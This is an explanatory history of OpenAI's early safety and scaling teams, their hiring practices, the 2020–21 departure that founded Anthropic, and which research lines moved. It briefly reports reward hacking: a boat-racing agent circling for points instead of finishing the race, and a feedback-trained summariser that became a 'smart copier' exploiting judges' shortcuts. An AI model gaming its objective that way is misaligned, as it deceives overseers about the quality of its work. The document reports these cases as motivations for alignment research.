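# Anthropic's founding staff and first-year hiring, 2021

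## What did OpenAI's safety and scaling teams do, and whom did they hire?

Anthropic is an artificial-intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude language models. A group of researchers, engineers and policy staff founded it in early 2021, just after leaving OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT. At OpenAI they had worked on making AI systems safer and on making them larger, goals that outsiders often treat as opposites. The teams they left are the obvious comparison for the people Anthropic hired in its first year.

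OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its founders and donors. Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, joined in mid-2016. A year later, he told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that OpenAI had about 55 staff (Wiblin 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). Much of what outsiders know about the early safety team comes from that interview and a second one the following year.

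### The work in plain words

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network predicts each next word in an enormous collection of text, and software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real word more probable. After enough training, a model given "The capital of France is" puts most of its probability on "Paris". GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. It could translate and summarise text although nobody had programmed it to do either, and it did both better when given a few worked examples.

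Scaling laws are measured regularities that predict how a model's error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. For size alone, with ample data and training time, the relation that OpenAI's researchers published in 2020 has this form:

L = (C / N)^0.076

Here L is the average error in predicting the next word, N is the number of parameters, and C is a constant the researchers fitted to their measurements. Making the model ten times larger reduces the error only to 10^−0.076, or about 84%, of its former value. The formula was attractive because a laboratory could train several small, cheap models, fit a line to their results, and estimate how well an expensive model would do before paying for it.

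The first version of these scaling laws contained a mistake, which Danny Hernandez, an early researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, explained to Greenberg (2023) in *How quickly is AI advancing?*. A developer with a fixed budget can train a bigger model briefly or a smaller one for longer, and the original paper misjudged the best balance between the two. Later work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that developers had been stopping training too early. Hernandez estimated that training for longer improved efficiency three- or fourfold.

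Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Amodei illustrated the problem it addresses with a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. An AI agent learning the game found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there collecting points, without ever finishing the race. The score was easy to compute but did not match what the programmers wanted. For a task such as holding a good conversation, it is hard to write down any usable score.

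In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published a remedy that uses human choices to train an agent. The agent begins by acting at random. Every so often, a person sees two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns from these choices to predict what the person would pick, and the agent trains to raise its score from that network. The process then repeats with clips of the new behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip this way from a few hundred comparisons, and Amodei told Wiblin that making them took someone about half an hour. Training on Atari games used a few thousand human judgements over about ten million steps of play.

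The second network in that loop is a preference model: a model trained on human comparisons to score which of two answers people would prefer. (Researchers also call it a reward model.) In the usual version it gives each output a number r, and the difference between two numbers yields a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either one. If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the model predicts that a person will choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until its predictions match the choices people made.

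Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal workings. One early technique, which Chris Olah worked on at Google, generates the image that most strongly activates a chosen neuron in an image-recognition network. If the image is full of dogs' snouts, the neuron probably responds to dogs. In 2017 Amodei, who called the field "transparency", thought it urgent but acknowledged that its use for safety was unproven. A network has more neurons than anyone can examine, so understanding them one at a time would not by itself tell an engineer how to correct bad behaviour.

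Large-scale training means training one model across many processors at once, with software that keeps the run fast and stable. It became a specialism because models like GPT-3 are too large for one processor. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's parameters fill 350 gigabytes, and the graphics processors available at the time held at most 32 gigabytes each. Eleven of them could barely store the model, and training needs several times more memory than storage. Engineers therefore have to split the model into pieces, keep the pieces synchronized and recover when a machine fails during the run.

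### How OpenAI organised it

In the summer of 2017, the safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, a theorist who had been writing about AI safety for years, and a third member was due to join in a few weeks. Amodei, counting more loosely, said three or four people at OpenAI worked on technical safety. TWIML AI's podcast page *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (November 2017) gives his title as team lead for safety research. Microsoft's undated event page *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei* lists human involvement in training, interpretability and safe exploration, which means letting a system try new actions without doing damage, among the team's subjects.

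The team's approach differed from some older work on AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, for instance, pursued mathematics and formal logic. Amodei preferred problems that researchers could test on current systems and that would still matter for much more powerful ones. He distrusted research without an empirical feedback loop because, he told Wiblin, people fool themselves so easily. He also described a general idea at OpenAI that anyone who wants to work on safety has to be at the forefront of AI.

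That idea largely explains why safety is so hard to separate from scaling in these years. In the *Gods and Demons* chapter of *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao writes that scaling laws, RLHF and code generation all began as AI safety projects at OpenAI. Hao is a severe critic of the people involved, but her account here fits the reasoning Amodei gave in 2017. OpenAI built its commercial products on all three, so their origin as safety projects does not settle what they were useful for.

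By the autumn of 2018 the safety team had about six members, with more due to join. Daniel Ziegler, who had joined that May as its first research engineer, described the team in *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), the second 80,000 Hours interview. Most of the team's projects had occupied one researcher, or one and a half, but around four people were now working together on RLHF for language. OpenAI's robotics group and the group training agents for the computer game Dota 2 were much larger engineering efforts.

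Christiano's part of this work grew into a team of its own. He had finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and, according to Filan (2021), eventually ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team. "Alignment" here means getting a model to do what its users or makers intend. The central worry was that people would one day be unable to judge a model's answers. Ziegler explained one proposed solution, amplification, using the example of judging whether a city's transit design is good. A person with ten minutes can't answer that, but can ask what the design would cost and what its economic benefit would be, and pass each smaller question to someone else with ten minutes, who may split it again. The result is a tree of small, manageable judgements. The plan was to train models to imitate the people in the tree, and then train a model to go straight from the first question to the final answer.

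Two years later the plan had become practical work on GPT-3. In *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, Christiano advertised for staff for what was then called the Reflection team. About 60% of the team's effort went into tasks too hard for people to evaluate directly. The main example was summarising texts longer than a human trainer has time to read. Weaker models, each working on a shorter passage, helped people oversee stronger ones. Another 20% went into applying basic alignment methods to the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI was selling, and the remaining 20% into conceptual research and experiments with debate. The team had seven members at the end of 2020, and roughly 70 people outside it supplied judgements and other input for training.

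Olah's interpretability group started later. Catherine Olsson, then an engineer at the research group Google Brain, mentioned in the 2018 interview that Olah had just announced he was leaving Google Brain for OpenAI. He led interpretability research at OpenAI until the end of 2020. His group had several people, but its exact size is uncertain.

The scaling group is the hardest to outline, and it is unclear how many people formally belonged to a "scaling team". Hernandez credited the original scaling-laws paper to "Jared and Sam", meaning the physicist Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Hernandez himself specialised in measuring progress across the whole field. He roughly estimated that, from 2012 to 2018, developers' spending increased the computation behind the largest models about 40,000-fold, while better chips added a factor of eight and better algorithms a factor of 44, which multiply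 to about 14 million. He told Greenberg that people who took such numbers seriously found the models after GPT-3 unsurprising. Some of the people who measured these trends were also among the engineers who trained GPT-3, and Amodei, by then vice-president of research, oversaw both groups.

In 2017 Amodei and Christiano spent a little of their time on policy, working out how laboratories might cooperate and what to tell governments. OpenAI then built a separate policy team under Jack Clark, a former technology journalist. Miles Brundage joined it in 2018 from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

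### Whom they wanted

In 2017, Amodei said that candidates for OpenAI's safety team needed an extremely strong background in machine learning and a deep interest in safety. Many people had the interest, but machine-learning talent was scarce. Amodei said that OpenAI did not lower its technical bar for people just because they wanted to work on safety.

Academic work was the standard proof of talent. Amodei called a doctorate in machine learning the natural way into the field, advised students to work with the best people they could find, and said that OpenAI recruited many of its staff from doctoral programmes, partly because it knew the professors. OpenAI was most eager to interview doctoral students with impressive first-author papers. Some people spent a year or two in a doctoral programme, came to OpenAI or DeepMind as interns, and took a job without finishing the degree.

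Yet the staff's backgrounds did not quite match the advice. Amodei had a physics doctorate from Princeton, on models of the brain, and had done no machine learning until he was 28 or 29. Colleagues came from neuroscience, mathematics and other parts of computer science. Amodei told Wiblin that skills transfer fairly easily from neighbouring fields, but he saw no reason for a young student who wanted to do machine learning to take a doctorate in anything else. Olah had never gone to college, and Amodei cited his path as proof that one could do without the credentials. Such candidates faced a higher technical bar, however, because they had no degree as evidence of their ability.

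The ability to build things could stand in for credentials. Amodei advised anyone unsure of their aptitude, including a seventeen-year-old with a thousand dollars for a graphics processor, to take a recent paper, write the code for the model it describes and get it working quickly. He considered this a good proxy for both graduate school and OpenAI's test for applicants, and said implementing models would be "greater than 50% of what your job consists of". For people from other fields, he suggested an internship or the Google Brain Residency, a one-year programme in which newcomers learned machine learning alongside Google's researchers.

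Ziegler followed that advice closely. He had a computer-science degree from MIT and research experience in proving software correct, but almost no experience in machine learning, and had taken leave from a doctorate at Stanford after two weeks. Amodei sent him a list, compiled by safety team researcher Josh Achiam, of about fifty key papers on deep reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error. For six weeks Ziegler and a housemate read one or two papers a day and reproduced a handful of them in code, sometimes working twelve hours at a stretch. One bug took them a week to find. Ziegler got the job after interviews in which he had to write machine-learning code and make it run.

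Ziegler's story may not be typical. He admitted that he had left gaps in the basics, thought most people would need longer, and pointed out that he could afford months without pay. He had also been admitted to a leading doctoral programme, which he later left. Olsson attributed much of her career to luck. She had left a doctorate in computational neuroscience at New York University after three years. She had written to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's technology chief, whom she knew slightly from MIT, and built a software tool in her evenings as a trial. OpenAI happened to need software engineers that spring. She worked on training environments for game-playing agents and on the Dota 2 project, so her experience is better evidence about OpenAI's engineering jobs than about its safety team.

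The demand for engineers had grown between the two interviews. Ziegler's arrival freed Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, another researcher on the team, to think about how their alignment schemes should work. A second research engineer had just started when Ziegler spoke to Wiblin and Harris, and a third was to begin the following week. The team had also opened a post for a general software engineer, with no machine learning knowledge required, to build websites for collecting human judgements, speed up the code and manage the growing number of experiments. 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) describes the same trend across several safety teams, but it is hardly independent evidence, since Olsson wrote it to accompany the interview.

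Research engineers still had to prove themselves in machine learning. A few good software engineers did trials with the safety team and left because they found the work too frustrating. When a machine-learning program is faulty, the results are often disappointing but there is no error message. Those who stayed found little difference between the jobs of research engineer and researcher. Ziegler estimated that perhaps 75% of a researcher's work was the same as an engineer's: writing models, running experiments, tuning and fixing bugs. Researchers also kept up with the literature and chose the research direction, and he felt free to move toward that role himself.

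Christiano's 2020 advertisement offered separate posts for machine-learning engineers and researchers but listed one set of duties for the whole team, and most members did some of them. The duties were maintaining code for experiments on large language models, monitoring training runs, working out why a model was learning badly, and building the systems that assigned tasks to the human judges. Everyone was to help decide what the team should work on. The advertisement emphasized the work and its importance for reducing the risk of catastrophe from AI, and did not mention degrees.

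Personal connections also brought people in. Hernandez was working at the video-streaming company Twitch and doing some forecasting for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety, when its head, Holden Karnofsky, persuaded him around 2016 that forecasting AI progress was the most useful thing he could do. Amodei was a scientific adviser to the same foundation. Ziegler came to the field through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with one's money or career and that counts AI among the gravest risks. Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* that many in OpenAI's safety circle were early adherents. She gives no count, and there are too few individual cases to estimate one. Still, both 80,000 Hours interviews came out of that movement and were meant to help with recruiting. Amodei ended his by inviting applications, and 80,000 Hours offered to coach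 promising listeners.

All this describes what the safety team said it wanted, mostly in the words of people who had got in. There are no figures for applicants, rejections or the share of staff with doctorates. The evidence is best for 2017 and 2018 and covers the safety team far better than the scaling, interpretability or policy groups, whose hiring criteria are largely missing. With that allowance, the profile comes down to these traits:

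- Strong machine learning came first, and an interest in safety did not make up for the lack of it.
- A doctorate and first-author papers were the usual credentials for researchers, though the doctorate could be in physics or neuroscience, and exceptional work could replace it.
- Applicants had to show that they could write working code quickly.
- Engineers shared in the research, and from 2018 the safety team had room for a software engineer new to machine learning.
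- The teams favoured people who wanted to run experiments on current models over pure theorists.
- Some recruits arrived through personal contacts and effective altruism.

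## Who left OpenAI for Anthropic, and when?

In December 2020, seven senior people at OpenAI announced that they were leaving to start their own company, which became Anthropic. By the beginning of June 2021, at least six others who had worked at OpenAI had joined them. One of the six, Ben Mann, appears in many accounts as an eighth founder.

Outsiders know about the negotiations behind the move mainly from two pieces of journalism that appeared more than five years later. Kevin Roose wrote one for The Atlantic, published on 29 September 2026, after interviewing more than 150 people and obtaining internal emails and chat logs. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* and 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026) retell it in detail in Chinese. The retellings agree on the main events but attribute one quotation to different people, so the small details deserve some caution. Keach Hagey and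 Berber Jin wrote the other for The Wall Street Journal after talking to current and former employees of both companies, and the Greek newspaper To Vima republished it.

### Why these people left together

Dario Amodei first considered quitting three years before he did. In late 2017 Musk, the main donor, was withdrawing and OpenAI needed money. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, took up the idea of selling governments the rights to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. That December, Amodei wrote to OpenAI's leaders that the plan would make an arms race worse. OpenAI shelved the plan once Microsoft invested. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the organisation had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

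Over the next few years Amodei stopped trusting Sam Altman, who became OpenAI's chief executive. While OpenAI was testing GPT-3 privately with customers, Amodei asked Altman which of them had approval, received a list, and later found a longer one. He also fought over the terms of Microsoft's $1 billion investment. If a safer AGI project comes close to success, OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with that project and help it. Amodei wanted a guarantee that Microsoft could not prevent this. He came to believe that Altman had given up that guarantee and misled him about it. Altman said he did not remember the dispute.

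Power and credit mattered too, and Hagey and Jin write more about them. Dario Amodei felt that Altman played down his contributions. Dario's sister Daniela was leading the language model project with the researcher Alec Radford, and when Brockman wanted to join it, she offered to step down rather than have him on it. In the spring of 2020 Brockman wrote a performance review accusing her of abusing her power to create bureaucratic processes. She answered it point by point.

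People who stayed at OpenAI remember the conflict differently. One former colleague told Roose that Dario Amodei often declared his own position morally right on safety grounds, which ended the argument and infuriated everyone outside the safety teams. According to 量子位, managers suspected him of using safety to gain control over decisions.

By 2020 the Amodeis had a circle inside OpenAI with private Slack channels, which colleagues nicknamed "the pandas". The seven who resigned came from more than one department and included the heads of research, policy and interpretability and the lead engineer of GPT-3. Concern about safety can't be the whole explanation, because Christiano was recruiting for an alignment team at OpenAI that same year. Trust in the Amodeis and distrust of Altman and Brockman seem at least as important.

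### What the two sides agreed about staff

In 2019 Amodei considered moving to DeepMind. His colleague Jared Kaplan suggested that everyone who cared about safety should leave together and start a company. A year later, Amodei and six partners had a secret Slack channel called BATNA, short for the negotiating term "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". They used it to discuss which researchers to take with them, where to find money and how many graphics processors they would need.

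Meanwhile Amodei was still giving Altman conditions for staying. He wanted his safety team to have the power to stop the launch of a new product. 龙 writes that Amodei expected a refusal and hoped at least to force a compromise. According to To Vima, Altman also came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, and Amodei replied that he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. Both accounts may well be right, since Amodei could have asked for all three things, but he did not get them.

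The group hired lawyers, and Daniela Amodei led the talks on what the participants called "the divorce". Besides the number of employees who could follow, the two sides discussed a ban on recruiting from each other, the fate of internal research documents and what each could say about the other in public. Roose reports these terms:

- The departing group had a few weeks in which to invite OpenAI staff to join them.
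- After those weeks, Anthropic could not actively recruit from OpenAI for a year.
- The group could take some internal research documents.
- Each side promised not to disparage the other in public.

Neither Chinese retelling gives a maximum number of people, and 龙 writes that the group could take the employees it wanted, so the limit seems to have been one of time. It is also unclear whether the year-long ban applied to both sides. They had discussed a mutual ban, but 量子位 describes the final promise as binding on Anthropic and mentions no matching promise by OpenAI.

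If the opening few weeks ended in early 2021, the year-long ban that followed lasted until early 2022. For most of 2021, then, Anthropic could hire someone from OpenAI only if that person had accepted during those weeks or made the first approach. The second route depends on the word "actively", which comes from a summary rather than the contract. These terms gave Anthropic a strong reason to recruit from OpenAI at once and look elsewhere afterwards.

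In the plan he wrote in 2021, Amodei imagined Anthropic as a safety laboratory with about 50 exceptionally talented staff, and estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. He had outlined the purpose of such a laboratory in a long memo during his last weeks at OpenAI. In it, he contrasted "market companies", which try to improve the world by selling useful products, with "public-good companies", which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mixture was 75% public good and 25% market.

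The founders made their first hires for a planned laboratory of about 50 people. The company stayed within that size at first, with about 40 staff in April 2022, but had about 160 by the summer of 2023. Palazzolo's organisation chart in *Anthropic*, last updated in May 2026, puts the workforce at around 3,000.

### From the December meeting to the public launch

At an all-staff video meeting in December 2020, after Altman gave the usual research news, Amodei announced that he and six other leaders were resigning from OpenAI to start an AI organisation focused on safety. In the chat window, staff asked who would train GPT-4 and who their new managers would be. Jack Clark, the policy director, typed "I love you all". OpenAI then removed the seven from the meeting, cut off their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops remotely.

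A few hours later the seven held their first video call as a new company. They had no computers, processors, data or settled name. Their first choice of name was Sparrow Systems, after a fable in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which sparrows look for an owl to help them before working out how to control it. Somebody else owned the web domain, so they named the company Anthropic.

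More people followed over the next few weeks. The trade publication AI Business found in *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) that most of those who moved had left OpenAI between December 2020 and January 2021. Public records show that Anthropic registered in California on 3 February 2021.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a business that can pay its shareholders but whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In California, the same term can mean a non-profit that may not distribute its profits. Every two years Anthropic must report to its shareholders on how it is serving its purpose, but nobody has to audit or certify the report. This legal form let the founders take investors' money, as OpenAI had taken Microsoft's, while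 committing the company to a public purpose, but it gave outsiders little means of enforcing that commitment.

Anthropic's founders first defined the company's purpose in 2021 as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found the wording in certificates that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state of Delaware. In later versions, the company changed this to "the long term benefit of humanity".

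The public launch came on 28 May 2021, when Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a Series A, a young company's first large sale of shares to investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. The other investors included:

- James McClave of the company Infotech
- Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook
- the Center for Emerging Risk Research
- Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google

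The sum was about an eighth of what Microsoft had put into OpenAI, and little more than 1% of what Amodei thought AGI would cost. It was still a lot of money for a company that would have fewer than 50 employees for at least another year. According to the announcement, the money would fund computationally intensive research on large AI systems. Anthropic wanted to make large models more reliable, develop tools to make them easier to interpret, and build human feedback more closely into how developers train and release them. Amodei said he expected the company to concentrate on research in the immediate term. The company was hiring researchers, engineers and operational experts, and it pointed applicants to a list of its team's earlier research, including GPT-3 and scaling laws.

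### The seven co-founders

Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research. Altman had agreed to promote him from research director in November 2019, between the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3, both of which his team produced. In 2017 Amodei had written a 26-page internal essay, *Big Blob of Compute*, arguing that machine intelligence is essentially a matter of scale.

Daniela Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. She had studied English literature and worked at the payments company Stripe, where she met Brockman, who later brought her to OpenAI. Before her promotion to vice-president, she had managed engineers, recruited staff and co-led the language-model project. She became Anthropic's president.

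Jared Kaplan, a physics professor, led the research on scaling laws. Sam McCandlish, who worked with him on it, was a research lead, and Tom Brown was the lead engineer on GPT-3.

Chris Olah led interpretability research at OpenAI, and two of the projects in Anthropic's launch announcement were also about interpretability. One of them, on "circuits", traced how groups of connected neurons in a network work together.

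Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director. According to Roose, Altman offered the rapper Kanye West early access to GPT-3 in 2020, but Clark blocked it because West's recent behaviour made him an obvious risk.

Five of the seven, counting Dario Amodei, were researchers or engineers, and several had trained as physicists. One of the founders had left OpenAI once before. Hagey and Jin report that in 2017 Musk asked for a spreadsheet of what each employee had contributed, after which between 10% and 20% of a staff of about 60 lost their jobs, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Hagey and Jin do not name this person, who must have returned to OpenAI before 2020.

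### Seven, eight or eleven?

Seven is the best-supported count of co-founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, refers to the Amodeis "together with our five other co-founders". The number matters legally because the co-founders are the only initial members of Founder LLC, a company that holds a single special share carrying 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, lists the members from the filing, and they are the seven people above.

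Other accounts count eight co-founders because they include Mann. Contrary Research, an investor's research publication, lists him among the co-founders who left OpenAI to start Anthropic. In the filing, Anthropic acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder but leaves him out of Founder LLC. Two days after the filing, Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the company had told The Next Web it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder.

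Mann may not have a founder's rights because he joined later than the other seven. They resigned together in December, and Wise writes that Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021. This is a weak guess, because the company barely existed before January and nobody could have worked there much longer than he had. Anthropic gives seven people the rights of founders and is content for others to call Mann the eighth.

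In June 2021 AI Business named eleven Anthropic employees who had worked at OpenAI. According to the headline, all eleven broke off to establish the company, but the article credits the founding to the Amodeis and describes the other nine as employees who joined. The list also leaves out two co-founders, Kaplan and Olah. AI Business seems to have relied on what employees had made public about themselves, since it calls Andrew Jones, the founder of Cartograph.ai, the only "publicly listed" employee from outside OpenAI.

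Putting the lists together gives thirteen people:

| Person | Role at OpenAI | Co-founder in the 2026 filing | Named by AI Business in 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Vice-president of research | Yes | Yes |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice-president of safety and policy | Yes | Yes |
| Tom Brown | Lead engineer, GPT-3 | Yes | Yes |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Yes | Yes |
| Sam McCandlish | Research lead | Yes | Yes |
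| Jared Kaplan | Scaling-laws research | Yes | No |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research | Yes | No |
| Ben Mann | Technical staff | No | Yes |
| Amanda Askell | Research scientist | No | Yes |
| Tom Henighan | Technical staff | No | Yes |
| Nicholas Joseph | Technical staff | No | Yes |
| Kamal Ndousse | Technical staff | No | Yes |
| Catherine Olsson | Software engineer | No | Yes |

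The known founding cohort consists of these thirteen people, who are the co-founders and the other former OpenAI staff who joined in the first months of 2021. Olsson is included only because she once worked at OpenAI. She had left for Google Brain by 2018, so she took no part in the walkout. The other twelve fit Hagey and Jin's statement that the Amodeis and "nearly a dozen other employees" left within weeks of each other. The real number may be a little higher. Hernandez, for example, also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic but is not on either list, and AI Business could easily have missed an employee who had no public profile in June 2021.

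Thirteen people would have made up about a quarter of the laboratory Amodei was planning. The group's senior members have also been unusually stable. All seven co-founders were still at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders*, published on 24 November 2026, a week after the company's shares began trading, describes them as leading it. Mann was also still there, heading a division called Anthropic Labs.

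## Which of OpenAI's lines of research moved, and which stayed?

The thirteen known members of the founding cohort came from several parts of OpenAI. The author lists on OpenAI's papers give outsiders a rough idea, which job titles don't, of the research they could carry on without the colleagues they left behind. If half the people behind a paper were at Anthropic a year later, the company had much of the experience that went into it, but if only one was, Anthropic had to hire or train people for that kind of work.

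### Counting the authors

Five OpenAI papers cover this research, and two of them are about scale. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how error falls as models grow, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3.

Two more papers are about human feedback. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used people's choices to train GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to write in a given style and to summarise. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) returned to summaries with larger models and more careful human judgements.

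The last paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), is about interpretability. It examines CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text, and identifies neurons that respond to an idea in whatever form it appears. One responds both to pictures of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider".

A person counts as having moved if they are among the 22 authors of the alignment paper that Anthropic published in December 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* by Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021). The scaling-laws paper, for instance, has ten authors: Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Tom Brown, Benjamin Chess, Rewon Child, Scott Gray, Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu and Dario Amodei. Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan, Brown and Amodei are on the Anthropic paper and the other five are not, which makes five out of ten,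 or 50%. The same check on all five papers gives these results:

| OpenAI paper | Subject | Authors | At Anthropic by the end of 2021 | Share | Who moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Scaling laws | 10 | 5 | 50% | Amodei, Brown, Henighan, Kaplan, McCandlish |
| Brown and colleagues | GPT-3 | 31 | 8 | 26% | Amodei, Askell, Brown, Clark, Henighan, Kaplan, Mann, McCandlish |
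| Ziegler and colleagues | Human feedback | 8 | 2 | 25% | Amodei, Brown |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Human feedback | 9 | 1 | 11% | Amodei |
| Goh and colleagues | Interpretability | 8 | 1 | 13% | Olah |

Matching people by surname alone would give a wrong total, because Mark Chen worked on GPT-3 and Anna Chen works at Anthropic. Three people who are not among the 22 co-wrote another Anthropic paper that December, but including them would not change the counts because none of them co-wrote any of the OpenAI papers.

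The five papers have 43 different authors, nine of whom were at Anthropic by the end of 2021. All of the nine except Chris Olah had worked on GPT-3. Alec Radford, the only person who is an author of all five papers, did not join Anthropic.

These numbers need some care, partly because Dario Amodei, a senior manager for much of this period, is named on four of the papers. Without him, the scaling-laws count falls to four of nine and the count for the 2020 summarising paper to zero of eight. Four of the thirteen people in the founding cohort (Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph, Kamal Ndousse and Catherine Olsson) are on none of the five papers, so the method misses nearly a third of the cohort. The author lists also don't show who stayed at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, had left for DeepMind more than a year before the walkout.

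The biggest weakness of author lists is that they don't distinguish someone who ran a project for a year from someone who helped for a week, but most of these papers also include a statement of who did what.

### Scaling: the leaders and half the hands

Kaplan and McCandlish, who led the scaling-laws research, both moved to Anthropic. So did Henighan, who ran the comparison with an older type of network, and Brown, one of four people who wrote the efficient code for the main type. Wu, Chess and Radford, who assembled the training text, did not move.

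The figure of 26% for GPT-3 hides a similar split. Brown and colleagues describe each person's work, and some of the main tasks divide like this:

| Work on GPT-3 | People credited | Later at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting the gains from scale and guiding decisions on model size and data | 2 | 2 |
| Running the training experiments | 4 | 3 |
| Writing the model code and training infrastructure | 7 | 3 |
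| Collecting and filtering the training text | 2 | 1 |
| Testing the model on human readers | 2 | 1 |
| Making OpenAI's computing clusters run the largest models efficiently | 6 | 0 |

Anthropic had people who knew how to plan a very large model and run its training. It did not have any of the six cluster specialists or Scott Gray, who wrote the fast low-level code for the graphics processors. Its engineers had to build their own training system.

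Almost all of the small group that measured scaling moved to Anthropic. *Scaling laws for transfer* (February 2021) was written by Danny Hernandez, Kaplan, Henighan and McCandlish, who were all at Anthropic by the end of the year. The paper studied fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, and found that larger models learn more effectively from it. That result mattered for training on human feedback, which is a form of fine-tuning.

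### Human feedback: one vice-president and new staff

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) came from the Reflection team, Paul Christiano's alignment group at OpenAI. Seven of its nine authors were on the team, and the other two were Alec Radford and Dario Amodei. None of the seven was at Anthropic by the end of 2021.

They had learned a lot that would have been hard to learn from theory. In the 2019 experiments, Ziegler and colleagues paid an outside company to have people choose the best of four summaries. After training on 60,000 of these choices, the model had become what the researchers called a "smart copier" that copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the unimportant opening. They suspected that some judges were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The researchers and the hired judges picked the same summary only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for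 random guessing.

For the next project the team changed how it dealt with the judges. Stiennon and colleagues gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. Judges now chose between two summaries, and they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. The 77% can't be compared directly with the earlier 46%, since guessing between two summaries would give 50%. The resulting model, with 1.3 billion parameters, beat the human-written summary in 61% of comparisons. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, did so in 43%.

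Christiano also left OpenAI, at the end of January 2021, but he did not join Anthropic's staff in its first year. He set up the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that began with a staff of one. That spring, in a public question-and-answer session titled *AMA*, he said he had left largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and he thought OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. He still runs the centre and also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to *Paul Christiano*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. METR, an evaluation group that began as a project of his centre, credits him on its own page, also titled *Paul Christiano*, with leading the research on the 2017 paper about learning from human choices. He later served as a trustee of Anthropic.

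OpenAI kept enough people to continue its research on human feedback, while Anthropic started a second effort. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, joined OpenAI in early 2021 to lead alignment research. Long Ouyang, from the Reflection team, was first author of the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions.

At Anthropic, people who had written none of the five OpenAI papers did most of the work. For the December 2021 paper, Yuntao Bai and Anna Chen ran most of the experiments on preference models. Kaplan conceived and led the project and ran some of the first experiments.

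His influence shows in the questions they asked. Chen compared preference modelling with imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, and measured how each improved with size. The models in the paper ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Preference modelling did much better, and gained more from size, when answers could be ranked from worse to better, as summaries can. When there were only two verdicts, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, the two methods did about equally well.

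Bai worked on reducing the cost of human judgements. He gathered a large amount of public data that already contained implicit preferences, including Stack Exchange answers, Reddit posts and Wikipedia edits quickly reversed as vandalism. A preference model trained first on this data then needed fewer human comparisons. Bai and Chen tested the idea partly on summaries that the Reflection team's judges had compared. OpenAI had published nearly 65,000 of those comparisons, so Anthropic could use them even though the team had not joined the company.

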